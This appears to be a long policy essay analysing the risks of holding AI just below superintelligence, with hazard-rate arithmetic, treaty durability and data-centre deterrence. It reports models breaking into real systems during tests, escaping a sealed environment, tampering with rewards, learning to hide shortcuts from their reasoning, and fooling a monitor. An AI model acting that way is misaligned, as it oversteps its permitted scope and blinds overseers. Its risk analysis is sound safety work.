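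In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes state risks from step risks. A state risk comes from being in a certain condition and grows with the time spent there. For example, a large asteroid is more likely to hit the Earth by 2050 than by 2040. A step risk comes from making a change and arises once, however long people wait before making it. Extra years spent just below the threshold should reduce the step risk of building the first superintelligence, but each one adds to the state risk of staying there.

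Averaging the two kinds of risk together can mislead. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a 10% chance that unaligned AI causes an existential catastrophe this century. Spread evenly over 100 years, that is about 0.1% a year. But much of the danger presumably comes with the step to superintelligence, so 0.1% is a poor guide to the risk in any particular year of a hold.

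### Adding up the years

The hazard rate, h, is the chance of a catastrophe in a given year if none has happened yet. At a hazard rate of 2%, a project has a 98% chance of getting through the first year and a 0.98 × 0.98 = 96% chance of getting through two. Its chance of getting through T years is (1 − h)^T, so:

chance of a catastrophe within T years = 1 − (1 − h)^T

| Hazard rate | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
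|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% a year | 2.5% | 4.9% | 9.5% |
| 2% a year | 9.6% | 18.3% | 33.2% |
| 5% a year | 22.6% | 40.1% | 64.2% |

When the total risk is small, it is close to h × T, the yearly hazard rate times the number of years. A project that cuts its hazard rate from 2% to 0.5% a year can therefore stay just below the threshold for about twenty years instead of five at the same total risk. A project that accepts a total risk of 5% can stay there for about five years at a hazard rate of 1% a year, or ten years at 0.5%.

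### When the hazard changes

The hazard rate probably won't stay constant. Suppose it starts at 2% a year and better safeguards cut it by a quarter every year. The yearly hazards are then 2%, 1.5%, 1.1% and so on. This infinite series sums to 2% / 0.25 = 8%, so the total risk can't exceed 8% however long the hold lasts.

This works only if the hazard keeps falling toward zero. If some of it comes from mistakes that no organization can fully prevent, the hazard stops falling before it reaches zero, and the total risk keeps rising. The table compares four invented cases that all start at 2%.

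| What happens to the hazard rate | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls by a quarter every year | 6% | 7% | 8% |
| Falls by a quarter every year, but never below 0.5% | 6% | 8% | 13% |
| Stays at 2% | 10% | 18% | 33% |
| Rises by a tenth every year | 12% | 28% | 70% |

A hazard could rise during a hold because the project runs more copies of its systems, admits more users or opens more sites. Computing power could double every year under Plan A. If the number of copies doubled with it and every copy carried the same independent risk, safeguards would have to halve the risk per copy each year to keep the total risk constant.

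That is too pessimistic for misalignment if Kokotajlo is right that extra copies of a familiar kind of system add only slightly to the risk. But each new user brings their own intentions. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes misuse of Claude that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including hacking, surveillance and biology. Each new site also brings its own staff and another chance of misconfiguration. A project could therefore run many more copies at modest risk if it limits how many people and sites have access to them.

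### Break-ins during tests

A misaligned system might cause harm despite the safeguards around it. Several incidents in 2026 were small examples. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organizations during hacking tests. In September the company added a fourth case, which dated from January and had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

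In all four cases, the instructions said the model had no internet access, but an outside partner had left the connection open by mistake. Anthropic first thought the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. After a closer investigation, the company concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them carry on. The worst case involved Claude Mythos 5, which published malicious software that 15 real systems installed. When researchers reran parts of that test with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model mostly continued, and it stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable.

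The models worked alone, didn't hide what they had done and pursued nothing beyond the assigned exercise. Anthropic had switched off the usual cyber safeguards for the tests, and believes the filters on one of its public models would have blocked the three incidents it studied closely. But one of its monitoring systems, which reviews records after the fact, would probably have missed the worst incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it had access to the model's written reasoning, which led it to treat the activity as not real, and about 50% when researchers removed that reasoning.

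Isolating a test properly doesn't remove this hazard either. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that, in an incident OpenAI disclosed in July, models escaped from a sealed test environment through a previously unknown flaw.

### Theft and misuse

A hold gives thieves several years to steal the same model. A stolen model that would be out of date within months during a race stays as good as any in the world during a hold. The thief can also remove its safeguards. In April 2026, before the break-ins came to light, Anthropic judged that its exposure was growing faster than its defenses, partly because its newest model was good enough to attract well-resourced attackers. It reduced the number of accounts with access to model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. The version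 of Plan A that Astral Codex Ten describes would go further, with guards searching people for USB drives as they enter and leave the data centers.

Searches do less to stop insiders who misuse a model without moving it. Some staff need versions without the usual safeguards to do their research, and over a long hold many people will have had such access. Mistakes can also give AI agents more freedom than anyone intended. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz lists a case from Anthropic's August report in which agents ran unmonitored with unrestricted access to sensitive resources.

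### Mistakes in routine training

Training continues during a hold, because alignment researchers keep retraining systems at the same level to test their methods. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), Google's October 2026 account of the model's safety, describes how such training can go wrong. In a small run that was not part of any released model, a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. The penalty was meant to discourage shortcuts, but it mainly taught the model not to mention them.

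*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes figures from a run with a penalty on the model's reasoning. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the model's answers became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without the penalty, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before.

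If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the number taken silently roughly quadrupled, while the number the model mentioned fell by about a tenth. Someone who judged the model by its reasoning would have thought it had improved. A project could make the same mistake on a larger scale and believe its hazard rate was falling when it was rising.

Other companies have made similar errors. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a fault that exposed about 8% of the models' written reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT), to the grading system. It affected three models before anyone noticed, and Anthropic had already made smaller errors of the same kind. OpenAI also accidentally graded some models' reasoning. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*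 points out that public evidence can't rule out a harmful effect, such as a model learning to stop mentioning misaligned aims it had mentioned only rarely.

Anthropic has also tested how much damage flawed training tasks can do, by deliberately training a model on 80 real tasks that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, tampered with its own reward and gave advice on building biological weapons to satisfy a grader. The company's released models didn't behave this badly in the same hacking simulations, so the experiment shows what poor quality control might lead to rather than what usually happens.

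### Staff who stop paying attention

Many of these problems lasted because people overlooked them or explained them away. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of that document, mentions a gap in the automated filters against chemical and biological misuse that the company didn't notice for eleven months. Anthropic says human reviewers also sometimes dismissed warnings about flawed training tasks as false alarms, and the tasks stayed in use too long.

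Convenience can also add to the risk. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with extra tasks that rewarded the model for accepting that a job was impossible. Staff found the version without those tasks much more usable, and the company released it. Anthropic now thinks leaving them out was a mistake and probably made Mythos 5 more misaligned.

A long hold could make people more careless, because each year without an incident makes the next warning look more like a false alarm. But it would also remove one cause of carelessness, which is haste. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing training tasks faster than its systems could check them, so it froze changes for about a month and flagged over 10% of the tasks for repair. A race-free project could order such a freeze whenever it needed one. It would still need outsiders to keep looking for problems after the staff have stopped expecting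 any.

### From incidents to rates

None of the 2026 events was close to a catastrophe, so we can't use them to estimate how often one would happen. Even the rate of break-ins depends on what people count. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records of hacking tests in which it thought a model might have reached the internet, and found three incidents, or one in 47,000. It later searched 481 million records of many kinds and found four incidents in all, or one in 120 million. When researchers recreated the conditions of the break-ins, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time.

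The last figure is the most useful for a project planning a hold, because it measures the model's behavior separately from how often the dangerous situation comes up. Mythos 5 rarely did serious damage, mainly because people rarely gave it the opportunity. A hold with many more copies and much longer tasks would create more opportunities.

The events show that safeguards can fail together. If an escape requires three safeguards to fail and each fails 10% of the time, one attempt in 1,000 succeeds when the failures are independent, but one in ten succeeds when the same cause always defeats all three. In the Mythos 5 case, the model's biased reasoning helped it continue the attack and misled the monitor.

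Some evidence suggests that models at a given capability level can become safer. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of the recreated tests, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. But in Anthropic's tests, the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so nobody knows how well the improvement carries over to real systems.

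Anthropic's risk ratings have gone up as its models have become more capable. In April 2026, it rated the overall misalignment risk from Mythos Preview as very low, while admitting that its standard of rigor would be insufficient for more capable models. By August, it rated the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings as low instead of very low. A hold would stop capability from rising and give safeguards time to catch up, although 30% is still far too high for systems with access to anything important.

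### The cost of waiting anywhere on the curve

Some dangers, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, add up with every year of waiting, whether the project stops early or holds just below the threshold. Alexander's list on Astral Codex Ten also includes falling birth rates, worsening politics and mirror life (organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules). He isn't very worried about these over five years. Over a longer delay, he expects the danger from AI to fall and the others to build up until further waiting does more harm than good. He thinks that would take decades, not centuries.

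Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at about 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics and 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war. Together these come to roughly 0.03% a year, far below the 0.5 to 5% in the first table. If the true hazard rate of a hold is anywhere in that range, the dangers specific to staying near the threshold matter much more than the background risks.

A simple rule shows how any yearly hazard affects the decision to wait. Suppose the step to superintelligence has a risk s of catastrophe, and another year of research would reduce that risk by a tenth. Waiting a year improves the overall chance of survival if:

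(1 − h)(1 − 0.9s) > 1 − s

This holds when s is greater than h / (0.1 + 0.9h). With a hazard of 0.03% a year, the project should keep waiting until the step risk has fallen to about 0.3%. With a hazard of 2% a year, it should stop waiting at about 17%. Besides its own risk, a dangerous hold therefore gives the project a reason to take a riskier step. A project in that position should first try to reduce the hazard, if necessary by going back to weaker systems.

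Waiting also means losing lives that advanced AI might have saved. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.7% of the world's population. Suppose a safe superintelligence would prevent all those deaths, and a failed one would kill everyone. If we count only people alive today and ignore the hazard of the year itself, another year of waiting saves lives on balance if it lowers the step risk by more than about 0.7 percentage points. Someone who also counts future generations would accept a much longer wait for a smaller reduction.

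This harm is smaller in a hold than in an early stop if near-human AI can cure diseases. Alexander hopes Plan A would produce a cancer cure by 2035, five years before superintelligence.

### Can anyone estimate the rate of something that has never happened?

Critics can fairly object that every hazard rate in this section is invented, because there are no past catastrophes to count. Spending a few years just below the threshold without a catastrophe wouldn't establish the rate either. Even at a hazard rate of 63% a year, a project would have a 5% chance of getting through three years without one. To show with 95% confidence that the rate was below 1% a year, it would need about 300 years without a catastrophe.

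In its 2025 safety report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind also called its estimates of harm from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons highly uncertain because there is so little historical data, but it still used them to decide which scenarios deserved the most attention. A project in a hold could similarly judge that model theft is a greater concern than staff errors, or that one safeguard reduces the risk more than another, without knowing the exact hazard rate.

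It can also split a possible catastrophe into stages and measure some of them. Suppose that 20 times a year a mistake gives a system a dangerous opportunity. The system takes the opportunity 30% of the time, monitoring fails to stop it 1% of the time, and 1% of the resulting escapes end in catastrophe. The hazard rate is then:

20 × 0.3 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0006, or 0.06% a year

If the reasoning that leads the system to take the opportunity always fools the monitor too, the third number rises from 0.01 to 1 and the hazard rate to about 6%. The project can investigate the first three numbers with drills, in which testers deliberately leave an opening and see whether the system uses it and whether anyone notices. It can't safely measure the last number, which probably depends most on capability. Such an estimate may still be wrong by a factor of ten or more, but it shows which failures would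 matter most.

The project can then work out the highest hazard rate at which holding is worthwhile. Suppose five more years would cut the step risk from 20% to 10%. The chance of surviving the step would rise from 80% to 90%, so the hold improves the overall odds if the project has at least an 89% chance of surviving those five years. That allows a hazard rate of up to about 2.3% a year. If the hold would cut the step risk only to 18%, the limit falls to about 0.5%. The project should set this limit before the hold begins, and agree then to switch to weaker systems if drills suggest that the hazard has exceeded it. This should be settled early because after several quiet years, staff will find it easy to explain away bad drill results.

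## How long would a hold last, and what follows if it fails?

A hold can end even if every safeguard works. A new government may withdraw from the agreement behind it, or voters and companies may want the next model badly enough to get the limit raised. If the hold ends before alignment research is finished, the race restarts from the capability level the project had reached, with whatever computing power the world has built by then.

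### The odds of a deal lasting

Lifland estimates a 35 to 40% chance that an international deal dissolves or becomes badly impaired within five years, though this is a personal guess with wide error bars. He expects dissolution and impairment to contribute about equally to that risk. An impaired deal could be more dangerous than a dissolved one, because governments might keep relying on inspections that no longer catch much.

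At the midpoint of his range, 37.5%, and with the same risk every year, the yearly risk is:

1 − (1 − 0.375)^(1/5) = 0.09, or 9%

| Years since the deal began | Chance that it still works |
|---|---|
| 3 | 75% |
| 5 | 63% |
| 10 | 39% |
| 20 | 15% |
| 30 | 6% |

Plan A needs the deal to last ten years, about five to reach top-expert level and five to stay there. On these figures, the deal has a 63% chance of lasting until the hold begins and a 39% chance of lasting through it. A shutdown meant to last 30 years would have a 6% chance of lasting that long. The risk probably isn't constant, though. It could fall as governments get used to the rules, or rise as AI becomes more valuable. The arms-control deals that Alexander cites lasted anywhere from about two years to a few decades, so they hardly narrow the range of estimates.

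Larsen's report that such deals often broke down in war games is weak support for a high figure, because players who expect something dramatic to happen may break a treaty more readily than a real government would. The games led Larsen to strongly favor measures that make a deal harder to leave.

People draw opposite conclusions from the risk that a deal will collapse. Lifland wants to get useful work out of AI before that happens. He argues that a collapse three years into Plan A would leave the world with a lot of new alignment research and better tools for making decisions, while a collapse three years into a shutdown would mean the world had gained time but much less research. One critic of Plan A agreed that a collapse is a serious problem but wanted to halt development first and then work on it, and saw no reason why moving closer to dangerous AI would help.

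### Is a limit easier to keep while AI is less useful?

Michael Dickens, who writes about effective altruism and AI policy, argued in July 2026 that pausing at human level looks harder than pausing as soon as possible. His simplest reason is that AI able to do most human work would be extremely valuable, so companies would lobby hard against any limit on improving it. Inspections would be cheap compared with giving up the next model. Rodriguez and Cox report that under Plan A the first monitoring equipment would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1 to 1% to the price of each new data center.

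Dickens also thinks a late pause would be harder to enforce. AI that can speed up safety research can speed up capability research too, probably by more, because gains in capability are easier to measure. If one person in a garage with the latest model can do work that once took a team of PhDs, inspectors will have trouble finding everyone who does it. *AI 2040* proposes, in a passage that a critic quotes in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, that the systems governments release to the public should be bad at AI research. That would limit people working in garages, but not company and government staff with access to better systems.

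His third concern is that cheap machine labor would change society so much that a plan to stop afterward might no longer make sense. He also doubts that a company can judge the risk fairly when stopping means a certain loss and continuing means only a possible catastrophe. He was thinking of a company that might lose its lead to rivals by pausing. The leaders of a race-free project wouldn't have that worry, but they would still be comparing a certain loss with an uncertain danger.

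Dickens grants one important counterargument. The public already dislikes AI, and if AI starts taking people's jobs, the anger may create enough political will to outweigh the money. He hopes this happens but doesn't think it's a reason to wait.

Under Plan A, that anger might not last. According to Astral Codex Ten, the annual payment to citizens is tied to computing power and rises as factories make more chips. Voters would probably be angriest after losing their jobs and before the payments became large. Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, says the payments help keep the deal together because people get something for their patience. But the payments would also make the deal harder to tighten later, since a government that limited the number of chips would also limit everyone's income.

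Lifland, by contrast, guesses that better AI would make a deal more stable, though he adds that fast progress could also destabilize it. The reply that a ban on new training is the natural place to stop seems fairly persuasive against a hold at top-expert level. By the time that hold began, governments would have raised the ceiling many times, and anyone who wanted to raise it again could cite each earlier increase as a precedent.

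### Limits that governments have tried

In June 2026 the American government briefly took two of the world's most capable models off the market. On June 12 the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company disabled both for everyone late that day (Kahn, 2026). Some "trusted" American organizations got Mythos 5 back in the last week of June (techpartner.news, *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*). The department then lifted the controls after Anthropic added more safeguards (Washington Examiner, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models*). Worldwide access to Fable 5 was back on July 1 (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

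The ban lasted less than three weeks, partly because of commercial pressure. According to an analysis on the legal site Lawfare, the government wanted a quick settlement because a long ban could shake confidence in the American AI industry. Two weeks before the ban, the president had dropped a planned 90-day review of new models after industry leaders argued that it would slow the United States relative to China. The final order allowed 30 days and ruled out mandatory licensing, according to the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. White House adviser Sriram Krishnan, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI #176 Part 2*, warned that holding models back for even several weeks would probably hurt American innovation.

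This only somewhat supports Dickens. Much of the pressure came from the fear of falling behind China, which a race-free project wouldn't have. The controls also ended after the company had improved its safeguards, which is how a well-designed pause should end. The episode also showed that a government can get a frontier model withdrawn worldwide within hours, which would be useful in a hold.

Political will can also grow quickly. On a Lawfare podcast recorded in August 2026, Kokotajlo described a petition in which about 1,000 AI company employees asked for governments to have the power to slow AI development. He said OpenAI and Anthropic had more or less endorsed it. After the hack involving Hugging Face, he raised his estimate of the chance of something like Plan A from 15% to 18% and cut his estimate for an unrestrained race from 30% to 20%. These changes followed alarming events, and a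 hold that worked well would lead to fewer of them, so support for it might fade.

Supporters of an early stop cite human cloning and nuclear power as technologies that societies have held back. Both cases show how much economic value may matter to whether a hold lasts. After scientists announced the cloned sheep Dolly in 1997, many countries banned cloning people, and nobody has credibly reported the birth of a human clone. Few people want a clone, and no large industry stands to profit from selling them.

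Limits on nuclear power have been less steady. Japan shut down its reactors after the Fukushima accident of 2011 and began restarting them for good in 2015. Germany closed its last three in 2023, after keeping them running for a few extra months during an energy shortage. Governments can give up a valuable technology, but they come under pressure to take it back when the alternatives become expensive. Germany could replace nuclear power with other energy sources, but a country that gave up top-expert AI after most of its people had stopped working would have no comparable substitute.

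The two cases mostly support Dickens's view that a limit on a technology is easier to keep before an economy depends on that technology. They can't settle the matter, though, especially since many people object to human cloning for reasons unrelated to its economic value.

### Dry tinder

How much a failed hold would matter depends partly on what people built during it. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Davidson compares Plan A to a city that halts a fire outside its gates, then builds huge wooden structures to study and guide it. If the fire then gets in, it spreads much faster than it would have before.

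Plan A restrains improvements in software from about 2030 but lets the number of chips grow, so the later a hold collapsed, the faster the resulting intelligence explosion would be. According to a supplement that Davidson cites, the world's computing power grows about fivefold a year until 2033, then by 25% to 100% a year from 2034 to 2040. He calculates that it will be about 100 times larger by 2033 and another 100 times larger by 2040. He also cites Plan A's estimate that each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion about five times faster. An explosion after a collapse in 2033 would then be 5 × 5 = 25 times faster, and one after a collapse in 2040 would be 5⁴ = 625 times faster, which he rounds to 600.

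Kokotajlo gave a lower estimate on the Lawfare podcast, where he guessed that ten times the computing power would make AI research about three times as fast. The table applies both estimates, and a still lower one for comparison, to an explosion that would have taken a year with 2030 chips.

| Effect of ten times the computing power | Length of the explosion in 2033 | Length in 2040 |
|---|---|---|
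| 2 times faster | 3 months | 3 weeks |
| 3 times faster | 6 weeks | 4 to 5 days |
| 5 times faster | 15 days | 14 hours |

One commenter objected that a year of progress can't fit into a day, because some steps have to wait for the results of others. If an experiment takes a week to produce results, more chips won't make it faster. The objection seems right about the most extreme figures. If even 5% of the year's work consisted of waiting that chips can't shorten, the explosion would take at least 18 days. But 18 days would still leave governments very little time to react.

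If a hold failed, algorithms as well as chips could fuel an intelligence explosion. Under Plan A, researchers publish new algorithms and governments decide which are too dangerous to use, so a country that left the deal could start using all the forbidden ones at once. More companies and countries would also own enough computing power to set off an explosion by themselves. Each would know that a rival might secretly reach superintelligence within a week or so, which would give it a reason to try first.

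How much this should count against Plan A depends on how dangerous AI development would have been without a deal. Davidson points out that if an ordinary intelligence explosion were already 99% likely to cause extinction, a faster one could hardly be worse. If the risk were only 10%, because a chip shortage would have prevented any explosion, building up chips could create the danger the deal was meant to prevent.

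Lifland's estimate gives a rough way to compare these cases. Suppose the deal has a 39% chance of lasting the full ten years. If completing it leaves a risk c of catastrophe and a collapse leaves a risk f, the overall risk is:

0.39c + 0.61f

If a race without any deal carried a 50% risk and a completed plan reduced it to 10%, Plan A would be worth trying as long as a collapse left the risk below about 76%. If the race carried a 10% risk and a completed plan reduced it to 2%, the limit would be about 15%. In both cases, Plan A stops being worthwhile if a collapse would leave the risk more than about 50% higher than it would have been without a deal. Someone who starts at 50% may doubt that extra chips could raise the risk that much, but someone who starts at 10% and thinks a shortage of chips keeps the risk low could easily expect it to double.

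### The level and the chips together

If a hold collapses, an early stop leaves more time to react because developers are further from superintelligence. But chips can remove most of that advantage. The next table assumes that an early stop leaves AI two years short of superintelligence, which is an invented figure, and that a stop at top-expert AI leaves it two months short, as in *AI 2040*'s default case.

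| Capability when the deal fails | No new chips | 100 times more, each tenfold increase making progress 3 times faster | 100 times more, each tenfold increase making progress 5 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early stop | 2 years | 12 weeks | 4 weeks |
| Hold at top-expert level | 2 months | 1 week | 2 to 3 days |

A project that stopped early while the world kept building chips would have four to twelve weeks, about as long as a project that held at top-expert level with no new chips. The figures for an early stop are probably too short, because people would still be doing much of the research at first and chips wouldn't speed them up as much. Even so, limiting chips could matter about as much as choosing the capability level at which to stop.

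The research done during a hold matters as well as the reaction time after it fails. After several years near top-expert level, people should know more about aligning the systems they are suddenly racing to improve. If that research had already produced trustworthy AI researchers, a week might be enough to use them well, but otherwise two years would be far more useful.

A collapse would also leave the rivals more evenly matched than before. Plan A makes research public and lets China narrow the gap in chips. Under the plan, China's share of the world's computing power rises from 8% to about 20% by 2040, while the American share falls from 80% to 35%. Davidson fears that China might then win a renewed race, which would probably lead to one dictator ruling the world. He doesn't consider this decisive, because he thinks Plan A reduces the risk of an AI takeover by much more than it raises the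 risk of Chinese dominance.

### Destroying the data centers

Plan A addresses this problem with mutually assured compute destruction, a deal under which the United States and China could each destroy the other's new data centers. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the plan could work without it but would be riskier. Both countries would have access to kill switches in the new data centers. In case someone disabled the switches, each country would also build its data centers within easy reach of the other, the United States in Mongolia and China in Canada. If war threatened, the owners would probably destroy their own chips to keep the enemy from capturing them.

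The United States and China would both keep the computing power they had before the deal, so if it collapsed, they would be roughly back where they started. In Davidson's account, each country's chips would also stop working unless they regularly received coded messages from the other country. Kokotajlo thinks that without an arrangement like this, frightened governments might fire missiles at each other's data centers and start a world war.

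Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed a predecessor to this idea, a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Any state that made an aggressive bid for AI dominance could expect its rivals to sabotage it. Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, replied that such a bid is harder to notice than the scheme's supporters admit.

Davidson has the same worry about Plan A. A violator could spend years looking for flaws in the monitoring equipment, with help from millions of expert-level AIs. It would need to hide for only a few days, long enough to copy its models and discoveries to a safe place so that it would still be ahead after losing its data centers. Davidson suggests that AI systems everywhere should refuse to look for such flaws, though he concedes that the people who strengthen the equipment also need to look for them.

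Carrying out the threat quickly could also be difficult. The violator might send troops to defend its data centers or disable the kill switches beforehand. Davidson therefore suggests keeping each country's armed forces well away from its own data centers. The arrangement becomes awkward with three or more powers. If Europe caught up and put some of its data centers within China's reach, the United States would have to trust China to destroy them if Europe broke the agreement.

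Davidson's greatest doubt is whether governments would carry out the attacks that Plan A threatens. Under nuclear deterrence, a country holds back from attacking because it expects retaliation. Plan A requires a country to attack even though it will lose its own data centers in return. If the United States broke the deal, China could attack and suffer enormous, certain losses, or it could keep its data centers and race. Attacking would also leave China further behind. By Davidson's figures, its computing power would fall from about half of America's to a tenth, because both countries would be left with the chips they had before the deal.

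They would also have to destroy chip factories and many of the robots, or the violator could quickly rebuild. By then, these factories and robots might make up most of the physical economy. Davidson notes that Nvidia has already persuaded the American government to remove export controls on its chips, and he expects far greater pressure against destroying an entire industry.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* adds that an intelligence explosion would be harder to detect than a nuclear attack. Radar can detect missiles in flight, but the first sign of an intelligence explosion might be a panel of experts disagreeing about some research records. Each country would also fear that the other might use the kill switches for some other reason. A country whose economy relied less on AI chips could gain an advantage by destroying everyone's, and an unstable leader might destroy them over something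 trivial. The plan also gives governments few options short of destroying the chips when they disagree. In the scenario, the American president and Xi Jinping settle one dispute over a new training method by threatening and yelling at each other on the phone.

One of Plan A's authors replied that they had left the rules loose on purpose and would welcome better ones. He also argued that openness combined with the threat of destroying the data centers would still be a large improvement on the present situation. That may be true in the early years, but the threat becomes less believable as it becomes more important. Destroying the data centers becomes harder to justify as they become more valuable, and governments have less time to decide as the data centers become more powerful.

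Davidson suggests getting around this by letting highly reliable AI systems bomb a violator's data centers without asking anyone. This would be a strange choice during a hold, because people would be giving AI control of weapons while still trying to find out whether they could trust it.

### More chips or better algorithms?

Capability can grow through more computing power or better software. Plan A relies mostly on computing power. Davidson's alternative is to ban new chips and chip factories and raise capability slowly by improving algorithms. If this deal failed, nobody would have 100 times more chips than before, and governments would have more time to react.

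He sees two main drawbacks to relying on better algorithms while the number of chips stays fixed. First, developers may need more efficient designs whose reasoning nobody can read, whereas more chips would let them build larger models that still reason in ordinary language. Second, algorithms are easier to steal than data centers, so secret projects would benefit more. Developers could reduce this second danger with better security, and by choosing algorithms that work only at very large scale or on specialized chips that a secret project wouldn't have.

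Davidson isn't sure which approach is safer, but he leans toward starting with software because it keeps more options open. If the new designs turned out to be hard to align, governments could allow more chips. If they had started with chips and then found that they couldn't reliably detect violations, they would have to destroy equipment that everyone's prosperity depended on. This argument is only half right, because starting with software is also hard to reverse. Governments can't uninvent an algorithm, and a leaked one could be anywhere, whereas they can find and count most large data centers.

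Adding chips makes more sense under these conditions:

- Inspectors can detect a violation within hours, and governments would really respond.
- AI that reasons in an unreadable form proves very hard to align.
- Secret projects have many hidden chips and lack only good algorithms.
- The risk without a deal is so high that a faster explosion would add little to it.

Fixing the number of chips makes more sense if the deal is fragile and developers can keep their methods from leaking. If Lifland's estimate is roughly right and the threat of destruction is as doubtful as Davidson thinks, fixing the number of chips looks like the better starting point. That judgment could change if hidden chips are much more common than the 1.5% that Plan A predicts.

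The choice matters most while a project is still raising capability. After it stops, it needs chips mainly to run more AI researchers and experiments, which help only as long as people can check the results. Any chips beyond that would mostly serve the rest of the economy, and governments could make them less dangerous by slowing the connections between them. Kokotajlo says this would make a data center extremely inefficient for training, though it could still answer customers' questions. A country that left the deal could install faster connections, but that would take time, and inspectors might notice.

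Governments could also let the number of chips grow for a few years and then freeze it. Using Davidson's figures for Plan A, a freeze in 2033 would leave the world in 2040 with a hundredth of the computing power it would otherwise have. If the deal collapsed in 2040, an intelligence explosion would be 9 to 25 times slower. The freeze would also sacrifice several years of economic growth, and with it some of the payments that might have kept voters supporting the deal.

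## Can alignment-relevant skills advance while general capability is held?

A project that holds the general ability of its systems fixed may find them weak at the research it most needs from them. It could try to improve only those research skills. Under the alignment roadmap published with *AI 2040*, developers holding at Min-H, the minimum level for a handoff, could still make "narrow improvements" that don't raise general ability.

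The table lists five skills that alignment research needs, along with abilities that a project might raise by accident while improving them.

| Skill | Use in alignment research | What might improve with it | How easy it is to score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpreting models | Finding out what a network computes and whether it deceives people | Design of more efficient networks | Fairly easy if researchers plant something to find |
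| Designing experiments | Finding the cause of a misaligned behavior | Research on stronger AI | Fairly easy when the experiment is short |
| Proving properties of software | Making monitoring programs reliable | Finding flaws to attack | Easy |
| Forecasting | Predicting how a training method will affect a new model | Planning of every kind | Easy, but often slow |
| Philosophical judgment | Weighing arguments that nobody can test | Persuasion | Hard |

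### More training for a finished model

The most direct method is to train a finished model further in one field. The model attempts thousands of problems, a program or another model grades the attempts, and training makes answers like the successful ones more likely. This can take relatively few resources. Thomson Reuters' *Thomson technical report* describes how at most three dozen engineers and scientists improved two open models from Alibaba's Qwen family across a wide range of domains. They took three months and never had more than 368 advanced chips.

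A strict treaty might still forbid a project from specializing its models. MIRI's draft bans further training of an older model beyond 10²³ operations, and by a rough calculation 368 such chips would reach that limit in about four days. A project under those rules would need an exemption.

The Chinese company Moonshot gave a finished model much more of this training when it turned Kimi K3 into Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that the model practiced on hundreds of kinds of task at once and improved in every domain. Its score on long coding tasks rose from 56% to 61%. Its hacking ability rose far more, as K3 had solved 33.3% of the tasks on Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws and a version of the new model solved 90.5%.

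Nobody had set out to teach the model to hack. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot traced the increase in the model's hacking skill to security material scattered through the general training data and to security tasks among the practice problems. Because Moonshot planned to publish the model's weights, it removed both from training and kept the ordinary coding tasks. The released model solved 81% of the hacking tasks. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives 85.7% for a rival open model from DeepSeek.

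Removing the security material doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but about five-sixths of the gain over K3 remained. The most likely explanation for most of that remaining gain is that a model that gets better at reading and fixing complicated programs also gets better at breaking them. Some security material may also have escaped the filter, and K3 had already learned a good deal before this training began.

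### Better tools and problems with hidden answers

A project can also give the model better tools without changing the model itself. One example is the proof-checking program that Claude used on software libraries, and simulators help with experiments in a similar way. Moonshot had K3.1 Pro build a simulated human body and teach it to walk. The figure collapsed within seconds at first, but over 167 rounds of work the model got it to walk for 11.2 seconds. When one approach to the arm movements failed, the model stopped adjusting it and ran separate tests to learn how the simulator behaved.

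Alignment researchers need that skill, and it came from general training. Withdrawing a tool is easier than undoing training, so tools are a good place for a cautious project to start. They can still raise general ability, since a simulator or a better way of organizing many agents is as useful for capability research as for alignment.

Better training data might help with the skills that are hard to score. The roadmap suggests giving AI systems problems that look unanswerable to them but whose answers people can grade. A model that knows only what people knew in 2005 could propose strategies for the following years, and graders could compare them with what happened. A model could design a rocket without being allowed to test it, and engineers could then build it. Researchers could also make a model forget a known result, or use a result they haven't published, and see whether the model finds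 it.

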